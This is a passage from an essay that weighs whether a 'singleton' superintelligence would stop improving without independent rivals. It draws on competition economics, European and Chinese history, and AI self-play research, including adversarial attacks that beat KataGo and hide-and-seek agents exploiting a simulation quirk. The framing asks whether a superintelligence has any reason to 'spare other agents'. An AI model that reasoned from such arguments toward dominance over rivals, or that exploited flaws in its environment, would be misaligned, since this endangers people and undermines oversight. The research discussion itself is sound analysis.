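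The curve bends because competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched firms. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and matched firms seldom pull ahead, so most industries are evenly matched and a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, matched firms soon draw apart and laggards barely try to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. In other versions of the model, innovation only rises or only falls as competition increases.

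Leaders in this model never innovate because of a simplifying assumption that whenever a leader advances, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore can't get more than one step ahead and has nothing to gain by trying. A leader that kept its discoveries to itself could get further ahead, so this result isn't evidence that leaders generally stagnate.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Competition and Innovation* (2013), Hashmi found that innovation among American manufacturing firms fell slightly as competition increased. His version of the model lets leaders get further ahead, and it can produce a rising curve, a falling curve or an inverted U, depending on how closely matched the firms are. In *Innovation and competition* (2012), Correa reanalysed the British data and found that competition and innovation rose together until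 1982 but were unrelated afterwards. A Japanese replication, also called *Competition and Innovation*, covered 1964 to 2006. It reproduced the inverted U when it gave every industry and decade the same slope, but the pattern became fragile when the slopes could differ.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, found the same problem with the original data. He replaced the quadratic curve, which has to bend back somewhere, with one that could level off. He still found an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that the curve first rises and then falls, but only because he kept the assumption that all industries share one shape. He also doubts that patents measure innovation well or that profit margins measure competition. In an earlier draft, he noted that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patents.

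Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", though Griffith helped discover it. They add that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Shapiro is more critical, objecting that models of this kind treat "more competition" as more imitation. The falling side of the curve therefore shows the harm done by copying, and may have little to do with having too many rivals.

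The rising side matters more for a singleton, but the data cover only part of it. The fitted curve starts at about 0.87, where competition is fairly weak and firms keep roughly 13 pence in the pound. We can't learn much by extending the curve from there to an economy with a single firm, especially when the shape of the observed part is disputed. The economist Massimo Motta, quoted in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007), goes further. He thinks the one robust conclusion of this research is that monopoly encourages progress less than competition does.

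### Europe's division and China's unity

A state that governs nearly everyone within reach is more like a singleton than a monopolist is, because even a monopolist has to obey laws and compete with other employers for staff. For much of the past two thousand years, one government ruled most of China, while nobody rebuilt an empire of Rome's extent in Europe. Many historians think this difference helps explain why modern economic growth began in Europe.

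Eric Jones argues in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe's many states were competitors that had to adopt one another's improvements or fall behind. Walter Scheidel goes further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that Europe's later growth depended on the failure of every attempt to reunite it. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). European scholars read and criticised one another's work across borders, and thinkers who displeased a ruler could often move or publish elsewhere.

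The usual example is the Ming voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages with enormous fleets, which reached as far as East Africa. The court then ended the programme, and there was no second Chinese government to continue it. In Europe, by contrast, Columbus could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

This example mixes two of the things people call competition. Rulers may support new ventures because they fear their neighbours, which is rivalry. But Columbus mainly needed a second person who could approve his voyage, which is diversity and doesn't require the two patrons to be enemies. A single authority could get the same benefit by backing several projects that take conflicting approaches. Arrow recommended something similar for research, where nobody knows at the start which approach will work. He suggested starting with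 a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. He thought this required researchers to share what they learned across projects, which competing firms are reluctant to do.

Geography may explain why Europe stayed divided. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues simulated the growth of states across Eurasia, using its real terrain and farmland. In the simulations, Europe tended to stay divided and China tended to unite. Either terrain or the location of fertile land, particularly the large productive region in northern China, could produce this result alone. This makes it less likely that Europe was divided because it was inventive, but it doesn't establish that division caused the inventiveness, since geography may have affected growth in other ways too.

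The most obvious difficulty for the thesis that unity stifles invention is Song China (960 to 1279), which had movable type, gunpowder weapons, the magnetic compass and paper money, and was probably more advanced than any part of Europe. Defenders can reply that the Song had strong rivals, including the Liao and Jin states to the north and the Mongols, who eventually conquered the whole country. This reply is fair, but it also weakens the story about the Ming fleets, because the Ming had rivals too. Defending the northern frontier against the Mongols was one reason they stopped paying for voyages.

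Division also led European rulers to spend much of their revenue fighting each other, and the Thirty Years' War killed a large part of Germany's population. Any gain in invention from rivalry has to be weighed against the people and workshops that war destroyed. Division was also not enough to make a region industrialise first, since India and other regions were divided for long periods and did not.

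Historians find it hard to isolate the effect of political division because there are very few cases. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, which differed from China in its coal, colonies, wages and laws as well as in having hostile neighbours. Biologists trying to explain the human brain have a similar shortage of cases.

### From monopolists and emperors to a singleton

Even if better evidence showed that firms and states reliably improve more slowly after losing their rivals, a singleton would do the same only if several other things were also true.

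1. The singleton weighs an improvement as a monopolist does, by comparing the extra benefit with the cost, and at some point finds the benefit too small.
2. The slowdown comes from the lack of rivals itself and not from weaknesses that human organisations have and a singleton might not.
3. The singleton can't supply for itself the variety and criticism that rivals supplied.
4. Nothing else keeps it under pressure. Some writers deny this even of past empires.
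5. The slowdown ends in a halt.

The second condition is the most doubtful. The British economist John Hicks joked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and Griffith and Van Reenen explain how that can happen. The owners of a company can't watch everything its managers do, so managers who aren't afraid of bankruptcy can work less hard, even when more effort would make the owners richer. Officials in a secure empire can do the same. People whose income or rank depends on the existing way of doing things will also resist a better one, and without foreign competition they can resist it for longer. Improvement may also stop when an able ruler dies, because the heir may be incompetent or may cancel whatever the last reign began.

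All three problems arise because a firm or state consists of many people with separate interests and limited lifespans. A single mind that doesn't age might have none of these problems. A world government would also count as a singleton, but it would have all three. An AI that ran as millions of copies would be somewhere in between, depending on whether the copies wanted the same things.

The fifth condition is stronger than the economic evidence supports. Arrow's monopolist still invents whenever an invention is worth more to it than it costs, and firms in the least competitive British industries still took out patents. A slow firm can lose its customers to a faster one, but a singleton has no rivals, so it could improve at a tenth of the speed and still get just as far, given enough time.

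## How competition trains AI systems in games, and where it stalls

Machine-learning researchers can test how competition affects a game-playing program by choosing its opponents, measuring how fast it improves, and repeating the training with one thing changed. Economists cannot run a comparable experiment on a monopolist by adding and removing a rival. Competition has produced programs that play better than any human, but their opponents have mostly been copies of themselves. Training has also sometimes cycled through strategies without overall progress, or left programs with glaring weaknesses.

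### How self-play works

A program that learns by self-play repeats a short loop.

1. The current version plays many games against a copy of itself or against earlier versions.
2. The computer scores each game, usually as a win or a loss.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the program to make the choices that led to wins more likely.
4. The new version joins the pool of possible opponents, and the loop starts again.

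The simplest pool of opponents holds only the latest version of the system. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) cites TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, as an early example.

Playing a copy works well because the opponent's level sets the difficulty. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let $p$ be the learner's chance of winning. Its average result is $p$, and the variance, which measures how much the results differ from game to game, is

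$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)(0-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a game's result is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 at $p=0.999$. A program that wins 999 games in 1,000 gets nearly the same result whatever it tries, so it can learn little from the results about which of its choices were good. A beginner who loses every game to a champion has the same problem.

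Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make the point with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If $f(v)$ is the rating of player $v$, its chance of beating player $w$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha[f(v)-f(w)]}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{df(v)}=\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. (Gavrilets and Vose used the same curve for contests between males.) The second expression is how much a small gain in rating improves the chance of winning. Against an equal it is about 250 times larger than against an opponent who loses 999 games in 1,000. A copy is always roughly equal to the learner, so self-play keeps this signal strong without anyone having to find suitable opponents.

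Players can learn from more than wins and losses. An amateur who loses every game to a champion can still study the champion's moves, and the most famous self-play program learned partly in a similar way.

### AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It had the rules built in and started by playing at random.

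AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, and its preferences form a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. After the game, with the result recorded as $z=+1$ or $-1$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

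$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong estimates of the winner, the second penalises differences from the search's move probabilities, and the third discourages extreme parameter values. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

The program therefore learns from the search at every move, even in a game whose result was never in doubt. So AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show how much the opponent alone contributed.

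After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that humans had developed, then came to play previously unknown variants more often. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

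Within months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. David Wu later built KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns in a similar way with far less computation. Outside researchers found its weaknesses because they could run it as often as they liked.

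### Hide-and-seek

Go has fixed pieces and a fixed board, but Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested whether competition could also teach agents to use physical objects. Their simulated world had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could push objects or lock them in place. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. Agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

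| Phase | What the agents learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million games later |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 10 million games after that |
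| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | After 380 million games in all |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

This is an autocurriculum as Leibo and colleagues described it, since each new strategy creates a new problem for the other team. Baker and colleagues had expected it to end with ramp defence. Box surfing surprised them, because it relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents push themselves along while standing on a box.

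"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no opponent and were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. The agents without opponents moved boxes often when the reward depended only on where the boxes were, but much less when it depended on everything they could observe. To get useful behaviour from them, a researcher had to decide in advance which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to use the boxes without that guidance.

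The agents also learned less from competition when their surroundings varied less. When Baker and colleagues made the surroundings less random, fewer phases appeared, and the agents sometimes settled for simpler strategies, such as carrying a box as a shield. MAESTRO, a later method that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, trains an agent for two-player games on selected pairs of an environment and an opponent.

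Baker and colleagues then gave their agents five new tasks in the same world, with some further training on each, to test whether their skills carried over. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the explorers and untrained agents at locking a box and returning to the starting point, at locking boxes in a hidden order, and at placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. They learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than untrained agents, even though the hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of games. By Legg and Hutter's definition, then, six phases of hide-and-seek added little intelligence. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately.

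### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play relies on the assumption that if each version beats the one before it, the latest version beats them all. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and after three steps is back to rock, even though each version beat the one before it. The bacteria that infect water fleas go through much the same cycle.

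Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of this symmetric, winner-and-loser kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the result when player $v$ meets player $w$, with positive numbers for a win by $v$. Then

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w)$$

A player's rating is its average result against everybody. The difference in ratings, $f(v)-f(w)$, is the transitive part. The rest, $c(v,w)$, is the cyclic part, which averages zero over each player's opponents, so any advantage over one is balanced by a disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses this split to train language models on preferences and proves that it is unique.

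For rock-paper-scissors, the results are:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three ratings are zero, so the whole game is cyclic and no strategy is better than another overall. Most games are only partly cyclic. Suppose Ann beats Bob by 3 points on average, Bob beats Cat by 3, and Ann and Cat tie. Each player's rating is their average margin against all three players, counting a tie against themselves, so Ann's rating is 1, Bob's is 0 and Cat's is −1. Based on ratings alone, Ann should beat Cat by 2 points, but the cyclic part of the game gives Cat a 2-point advantage over Ann, so they tie. The cyclic part also gives Ann a 2-point advantage over Bob, and Bob a 2-point advantage over Cat.

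According to *A-PSRO* (2023), learning methods that make small improvements often stagnate in the cyclic part of real games. A larger pool of opponents helps. If the rock-paper-scissors program trains against all its earlier versions, it first learns paper, as before. Its pool now holds one rock player and one paper player, and the best reply is still paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. The program switches to scissors only once paper players dominate the pool. Over a long run, the shares of the three strategies approach a third each. A player who chooses at random in those proportions cannot be exploited. Game theorists call this balance a Nash equilibrium.

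Balduzzi and colleagues tested several ways of using a pool of players on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Every division loses to some other, as 4-3-3 does to 5-4-1. The most successful method trained each good player against the opponents it already beat or tied with, which made it more specialised. Training players to fix their weaknesses would have made them more alike, because a rock player in rock-paper-scissors that learns to beat paper becomes a scissors player. Plain self-play came last when the researchers kept only its final version. When they kept all its versions as a team, it slightly outperformed two of the three pool methods at Blotto, so much of the benefit in that game may come from keeping old opponents.

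### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game of war and economic management in which players see only part of the map and choose among about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Its strategies form many cycles, because an army that defeats one kind of opponent is weak against another. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained a program called AlphaStar to play the game against a pool of opponents they called a league.

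The league had three kinds of agent. Main agents tried to beat everyone and played most often against the opponents they struggled to beat. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new lines of attack. Three main agents (one for each of the game's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters trained for 44 days. Their training produced almost 900 frozen versions, which served as opponents. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

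DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws. The friend doesn't need to beat everyone, so an exploiter can be weak overall and still be a valuable opponent.

In smaller experiments on one map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each ingredient added. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents that trained only by simple self-play reached 1,519, close to the rating of main agents alone, but this rating didn't reflect how much they had forgotten. Against the past version of themselves they found hardest to beat, they won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for agents that also trained against past versions.

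AlphaStar's agents also needed human data. Before entering the league, they learned to imitate recorded human games. This alone made them better than 84% of human players, and a penalty later kept them from drifting too far from human styles. Without any human data, an agent in the smaller experiments reached a rating of only 149, while the easiest opponent built into the game scored 418. StarCraft has so many possible actions that agents starting from nothing rarely find a sensible plan by chance. Independent minds therefore contributed to AlphaStar's skill, but they did so through recordings and never had to compete with it during its training.

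*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several later improvements to the league. In one, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent gave each exploiter a particular goal, which made it much better at finding weaknesses. They also enabled agents to respond to an opponent's strategy during the game.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo Zero trained smoothly, without the cycling and forgetting that earlier researchers had reported. Some theorists argued that cycles in games like Go shrink as players get stronger. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a large cycle at the highest level of play.

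Researchers trained a program, the adversary, only to beat the Go program KataGo, which stayed fixed while the adversary learned. Since a beginner learns little from losing every game, the adversary started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It found a strange strategy, which is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

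The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it won over 97% of their games when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. Human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, can easily beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

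KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the trick was already under way. After this change, the original adversary rarely won, but with further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

- KataGo's own defence, with over twice as much practice on such positions, still failed. One new adversary won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another won 56% with a new version of the ring, even against very deep search.
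- In a simulated arms race, an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it under very deep search. A separately trained attacker won 81% at a shallower setting with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, but only 4% when KataGo searched more deeply.
- A Go program built on a different kind of neural network, the vision transformer, lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

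The third result suggests that the original type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is identical in strength and reasoning may never push the learner into unfamiliar positions. If KataGo never builds a vulnerable ring against itself, or never attacks one properly, it gets no chance to learn the danger.

This is the best support in the research on games for premise 3, the claim that a mind can't replace independent rivals with opponents of its own making. But independent rivals had not found the weakness either. People had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. A program built to exploit KataGo found it, and the owner of any system can build such a program. *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that language models became more resistant to attack when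 they trained against attackers that kept learning than when they trained against fixed ones.

The arms race in Go shows that such opponents don't guarantee success. The attackers may have been too few and too similar, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, but neither they nor anyone before them had shown this.

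### Harder tasks without an opponent

An opponent is useful partly because it supplies new problems at the right level of difficulty. POET, the system that designs its own terrain, does something similar without an opponent. It makes small changes to an obstacle course for simulated two-legged walkers and keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on another. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) reports that the system solved many courses that a walker could not learn by practising on them directly or by working through steadily harder versions. Walkers sometimes had to learn something on a quite different course first. The demonstration was small, though, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) points out that engineers would effectively have to redesign the original system for each new kind of problem.

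Some later systems train a program to design tasks for the learner. If that program earns rewards whenever the learner fails, it will soon design tasks that nobody can do. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, rewards the designer for tasks on which a second learner does well and the first does badly, since those must be possible. The designer adapts to the first learner and gains from its failures, so it is something like a rival within the training system. MADRID, another method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searches directly for situations in which a trained agent goes wrong, so it can expose weaknesses without training an attacker.

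### Copies as opponents and the limits of a game

Premise 1 defines a rival as an independent agent, and by that definition none of the three famous systems had one during training. In most of the hide-and-seek experiments, a single set of network parameters controlled every hider and every seeker. Baker and colleagues also made the agents more separate by giving each its own parameters. All six phases still appeared, but the agents needed more games to reach them. AlphaStar's league was more varied, but its members all began with the same training to imitate human play and belonged to the same project.

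These systems show that a learner can go from random moves to superhuman play in a hard game without an independent rival. They do not refute premise 1, because none kept improving without limit. A defender of the premise could weaken it to say that growth needs some opponent, even a copy of the learner. But a superintelligence could copy itself, so the weaker premise gives it no reason to spare other agents.

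An AI system that plays against a copy of itself also can't learn more than the game contains. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so their results have no variance and they have nothing left to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who choose at random win equally often, and the variance stays high, but neither can improve. Evenly matched opponents are therefore useful only while the game still rewards some ability they lack.

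Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their version of hide-and-seek probably had no seventh phase to discover. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and its best programs may still be far from perfect play. The ring attack shows that KataGo stopped learning about one danger long before it had learned everything it could from Go, and a different opponent could help in such a case. When a game has nothing left to learn, a new opponent doesn't help, and the rules or surroundings have to change, as the courses do in POET. Even then growth may slow, as it did for AdA despite its huge supply of tasks.

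## Whether gains from competition carry over to general ability in AI

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go through self-play, but it can't do anything else. Premise 1 is about intelligence across many environments, so gains from competition support it only if they also improve performance on tasks without opponents. Researchers call this transfer, and the hide-and-seek agents showed little of it.

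Since 2025, researchers have looked for transfer in language models, which learn to predict text and can then attempt almost any task described in words. Transfer is easy to measure in these models because the same model can play poker in writing and then take a maths exam.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a language model scores 45 on an exam, plays thousands of games against itself, and then scores 60. Competition may have helped, but so may the practice in writing out its reasoning, and the same amount of practice on crossword puzzles might have done as much. To find out, researchers need a second copy of the model that gets equal training without an opponent. If the model scores $S_0$ before training, $S_C$ after competitive training and $S_N$ after non-competitive training, then

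$$\text{transfer}=S_C-S_0,\qquad \text{contribution of competition}=S_C-S_N$$

The contribution of competition can be zero or negative even when transfer is large.

Both copies should be trained with the same amount of computation, since more training of almost any kind may raise scores. The exam should be unlike the game and preferably newer than the model, because its training data may otherwise include the questions. The experiment should also cover models from several developers, because a method that works on one family of models may fail on another.

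### Learning maths from noughts and crosses

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple trading negotiation. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move, so training reinforced the winner's reasoning as well as its moves. The models practised no maths, but Liu and colleagues tested them on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), six of them in mathematics. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

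| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All five models improved with self-play, by between 1.4 and 10.5 points. For the two Qwen base models, made by Alibaba, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain.

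Models that played against random moves got worse, and models that played only against a fixed version of Google's Gemini improved at first and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent has to keep adapting. A shortage of close games can't explain the levelling off, because the model trained against Gemini was winning 62.5% of its games late in training. By the variance formula for self-play, its results still carried almost as much information as those of an even match (0.234 against 0.25). More plausibly, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the model had found tricks that worked on Gemini in particular. Gemini came from outside but did not adapt, so it was not a rival in the full sense, and a copy that adapted was the better opponent.

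It is strange that such simple games help with maths. Game theorists solved the three-card poker game in 1950, yet training on it alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. The game contains too little mathematics to explain this gain, and Liu and colleagues think the model learned habits of reasoning. They had another language model classify 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Among those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

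Winning does not always require these habits. When Liu and colleagues removed a correction for one side's advantage in each game, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and just named a move, and their score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play teaches game-specific tricks because it rewards only the final result, and proposes giving extra weight to games whose reasoning would apply elsewhere. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a search that ranks alternative moves, much as AlphaGo Zero did. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six maths benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, though the benefit depended on whether a model could turn the rankings into decisions.

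Liu and colleagues mainly compared self-play with imitation and with training against weaker opponents. These comparisons are a good test of whether self-play works better than other ways of using games, but they don't show whether puzzles without an opponent would have worked as well.

### Games against ordinary problems

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, came closer to a fair test. They had language models invent 26 new two-player games and write the code for them. A model from another family then wrote its own version from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game on which the two versions disagreed. A large teacher model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller models imitated the same teacher's solutions to problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, with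 the same amount of text. Finally, the models that had learned from games played against themselves. Their average scores on 13 benchmarks were:

| Model | Before | Imitating solutions to ordinary problems | Imitating games | Imitating games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
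| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Three models scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher after training on games than after training on ordinary problems, while a fourth scored 5.8 points lower. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points through transfer in the imitation stage, but competition contributed only 1.7.

Even that figure may overstate the benefit of competition, because a model that imitates a game has no opponent and learns from what the teacher wrote while playing. The written reasoning seems to produce the gain, since models trained only on the teacher's moves scored far lower than before training (Qwen3-4B-Base dropped from 45.5 to 28.8). But training on moves alone also teaches a model to answer without thinking, which could explain part of the drop.

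Diversity of games helped more than quantity. With the number of games held constant, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 lifted the average from 59.1 to 63.5. With all the families included, adding games beyond about 1,000 made almost no difference.

The models competed only in the self-play stage, which added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Li and colleagues gave no matching stage to the copies trained on ordinary problems, arguing that annotated data has no further use at that point. But a maths problem with a known answer can supply a reward just as the result of a game can, so a fair test of self-play would have let those copies practise on such problems for the same length of time.

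### Proposers and solvers

In two other well-known experiments, a model invents problems for itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve small programming tasks, such as predicting what a program will print. A computer ran each program to check the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

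The proposer thus gains when the solver usually fails but earns nothing for an impossible task. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger and Solver, and the Challenger's main reward is

$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. The reward is highest when half of them agree. A Challenger of this kind resembles a good tutor more than an enemy, so both experiments are only partly competitive.

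Practice on programming improved models' mathematics in Absolute Zero. Qwen2.5-7B's score on six maths benchmarks rose from 27.5 to 38.4, and the score of a version specialised in code rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the proposer's training mattered by training only the solver. The overall score, which combines maths and coding, still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Four-fifths of the gain therefore remained without a proposer that learned to exploit the solver's failures.

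Their results also include a comparison with training that had no proposer. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same Qwen2.5-7B and practised on 57,000 existing maths problems, scored 48.6 overall. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of training. The code-specialised version of Absolute Zero scored higher still, at 50.4, but it started from a different model.

Training the Challenger made more difference in R-Zero. On seven maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with an untrained Challenger and to 49.9 with a trained one. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained Challenger and to 53.7 with a trained one, so most of its gain came without training the Challenger. The maths practice also raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general benchmarks.

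Huang and colleagues found that the improvement did not last. Their smallest model peaked after one round and a model of 4 billion parameters after three, and further training made them worse. R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times and a different answer each of the other times. R-Zero treats 12 as correct and gives the Challenger the top score for difficulty. If the right answer is 15, the Solver is then trained to give a wrong answer. As the questions became harder, the accuracy of the answers R-Zero treated as correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat.

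Other systems have had similar trouble. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models don't sustain learning for long, because the problems they invent get worse. Researchers have postponed the decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) kept a model improving for five rounds by making the questions more varied. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), which adds a third role, reports improvement for over 250 training steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero's Solver. But a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes a study in which collapse was the default unless the system both filtered its training data and tied its rewards to something real. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such systems should actively seek information from outside. That information could come from a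 library or a laboratory as well as from a rival.

### Programs that fight each other

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) named their method after Van Valen's hypothesis. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and modified warriors, and selection kept the successful ones.

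Kumar and colleagues first evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors that humans had written. Together the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. In a further experiment, each new warrior fought the champions of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the champions became better at fighting human warriors they had never met, and one of them beat about 80%. Cycles like rock-paper-scissors were 77% rarer when new warriors faced all the earlier champions instead of only the latest.

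This is good evidence that a changing series of opponents can produce broader skill than a single fixed opponent. It doesn't show whether the change or the variety was responsible, since a warrior trained against fifty different human programs might also have become a generalist. Later champions were also the product of more search, because each round started from the champions of earlier rounds.

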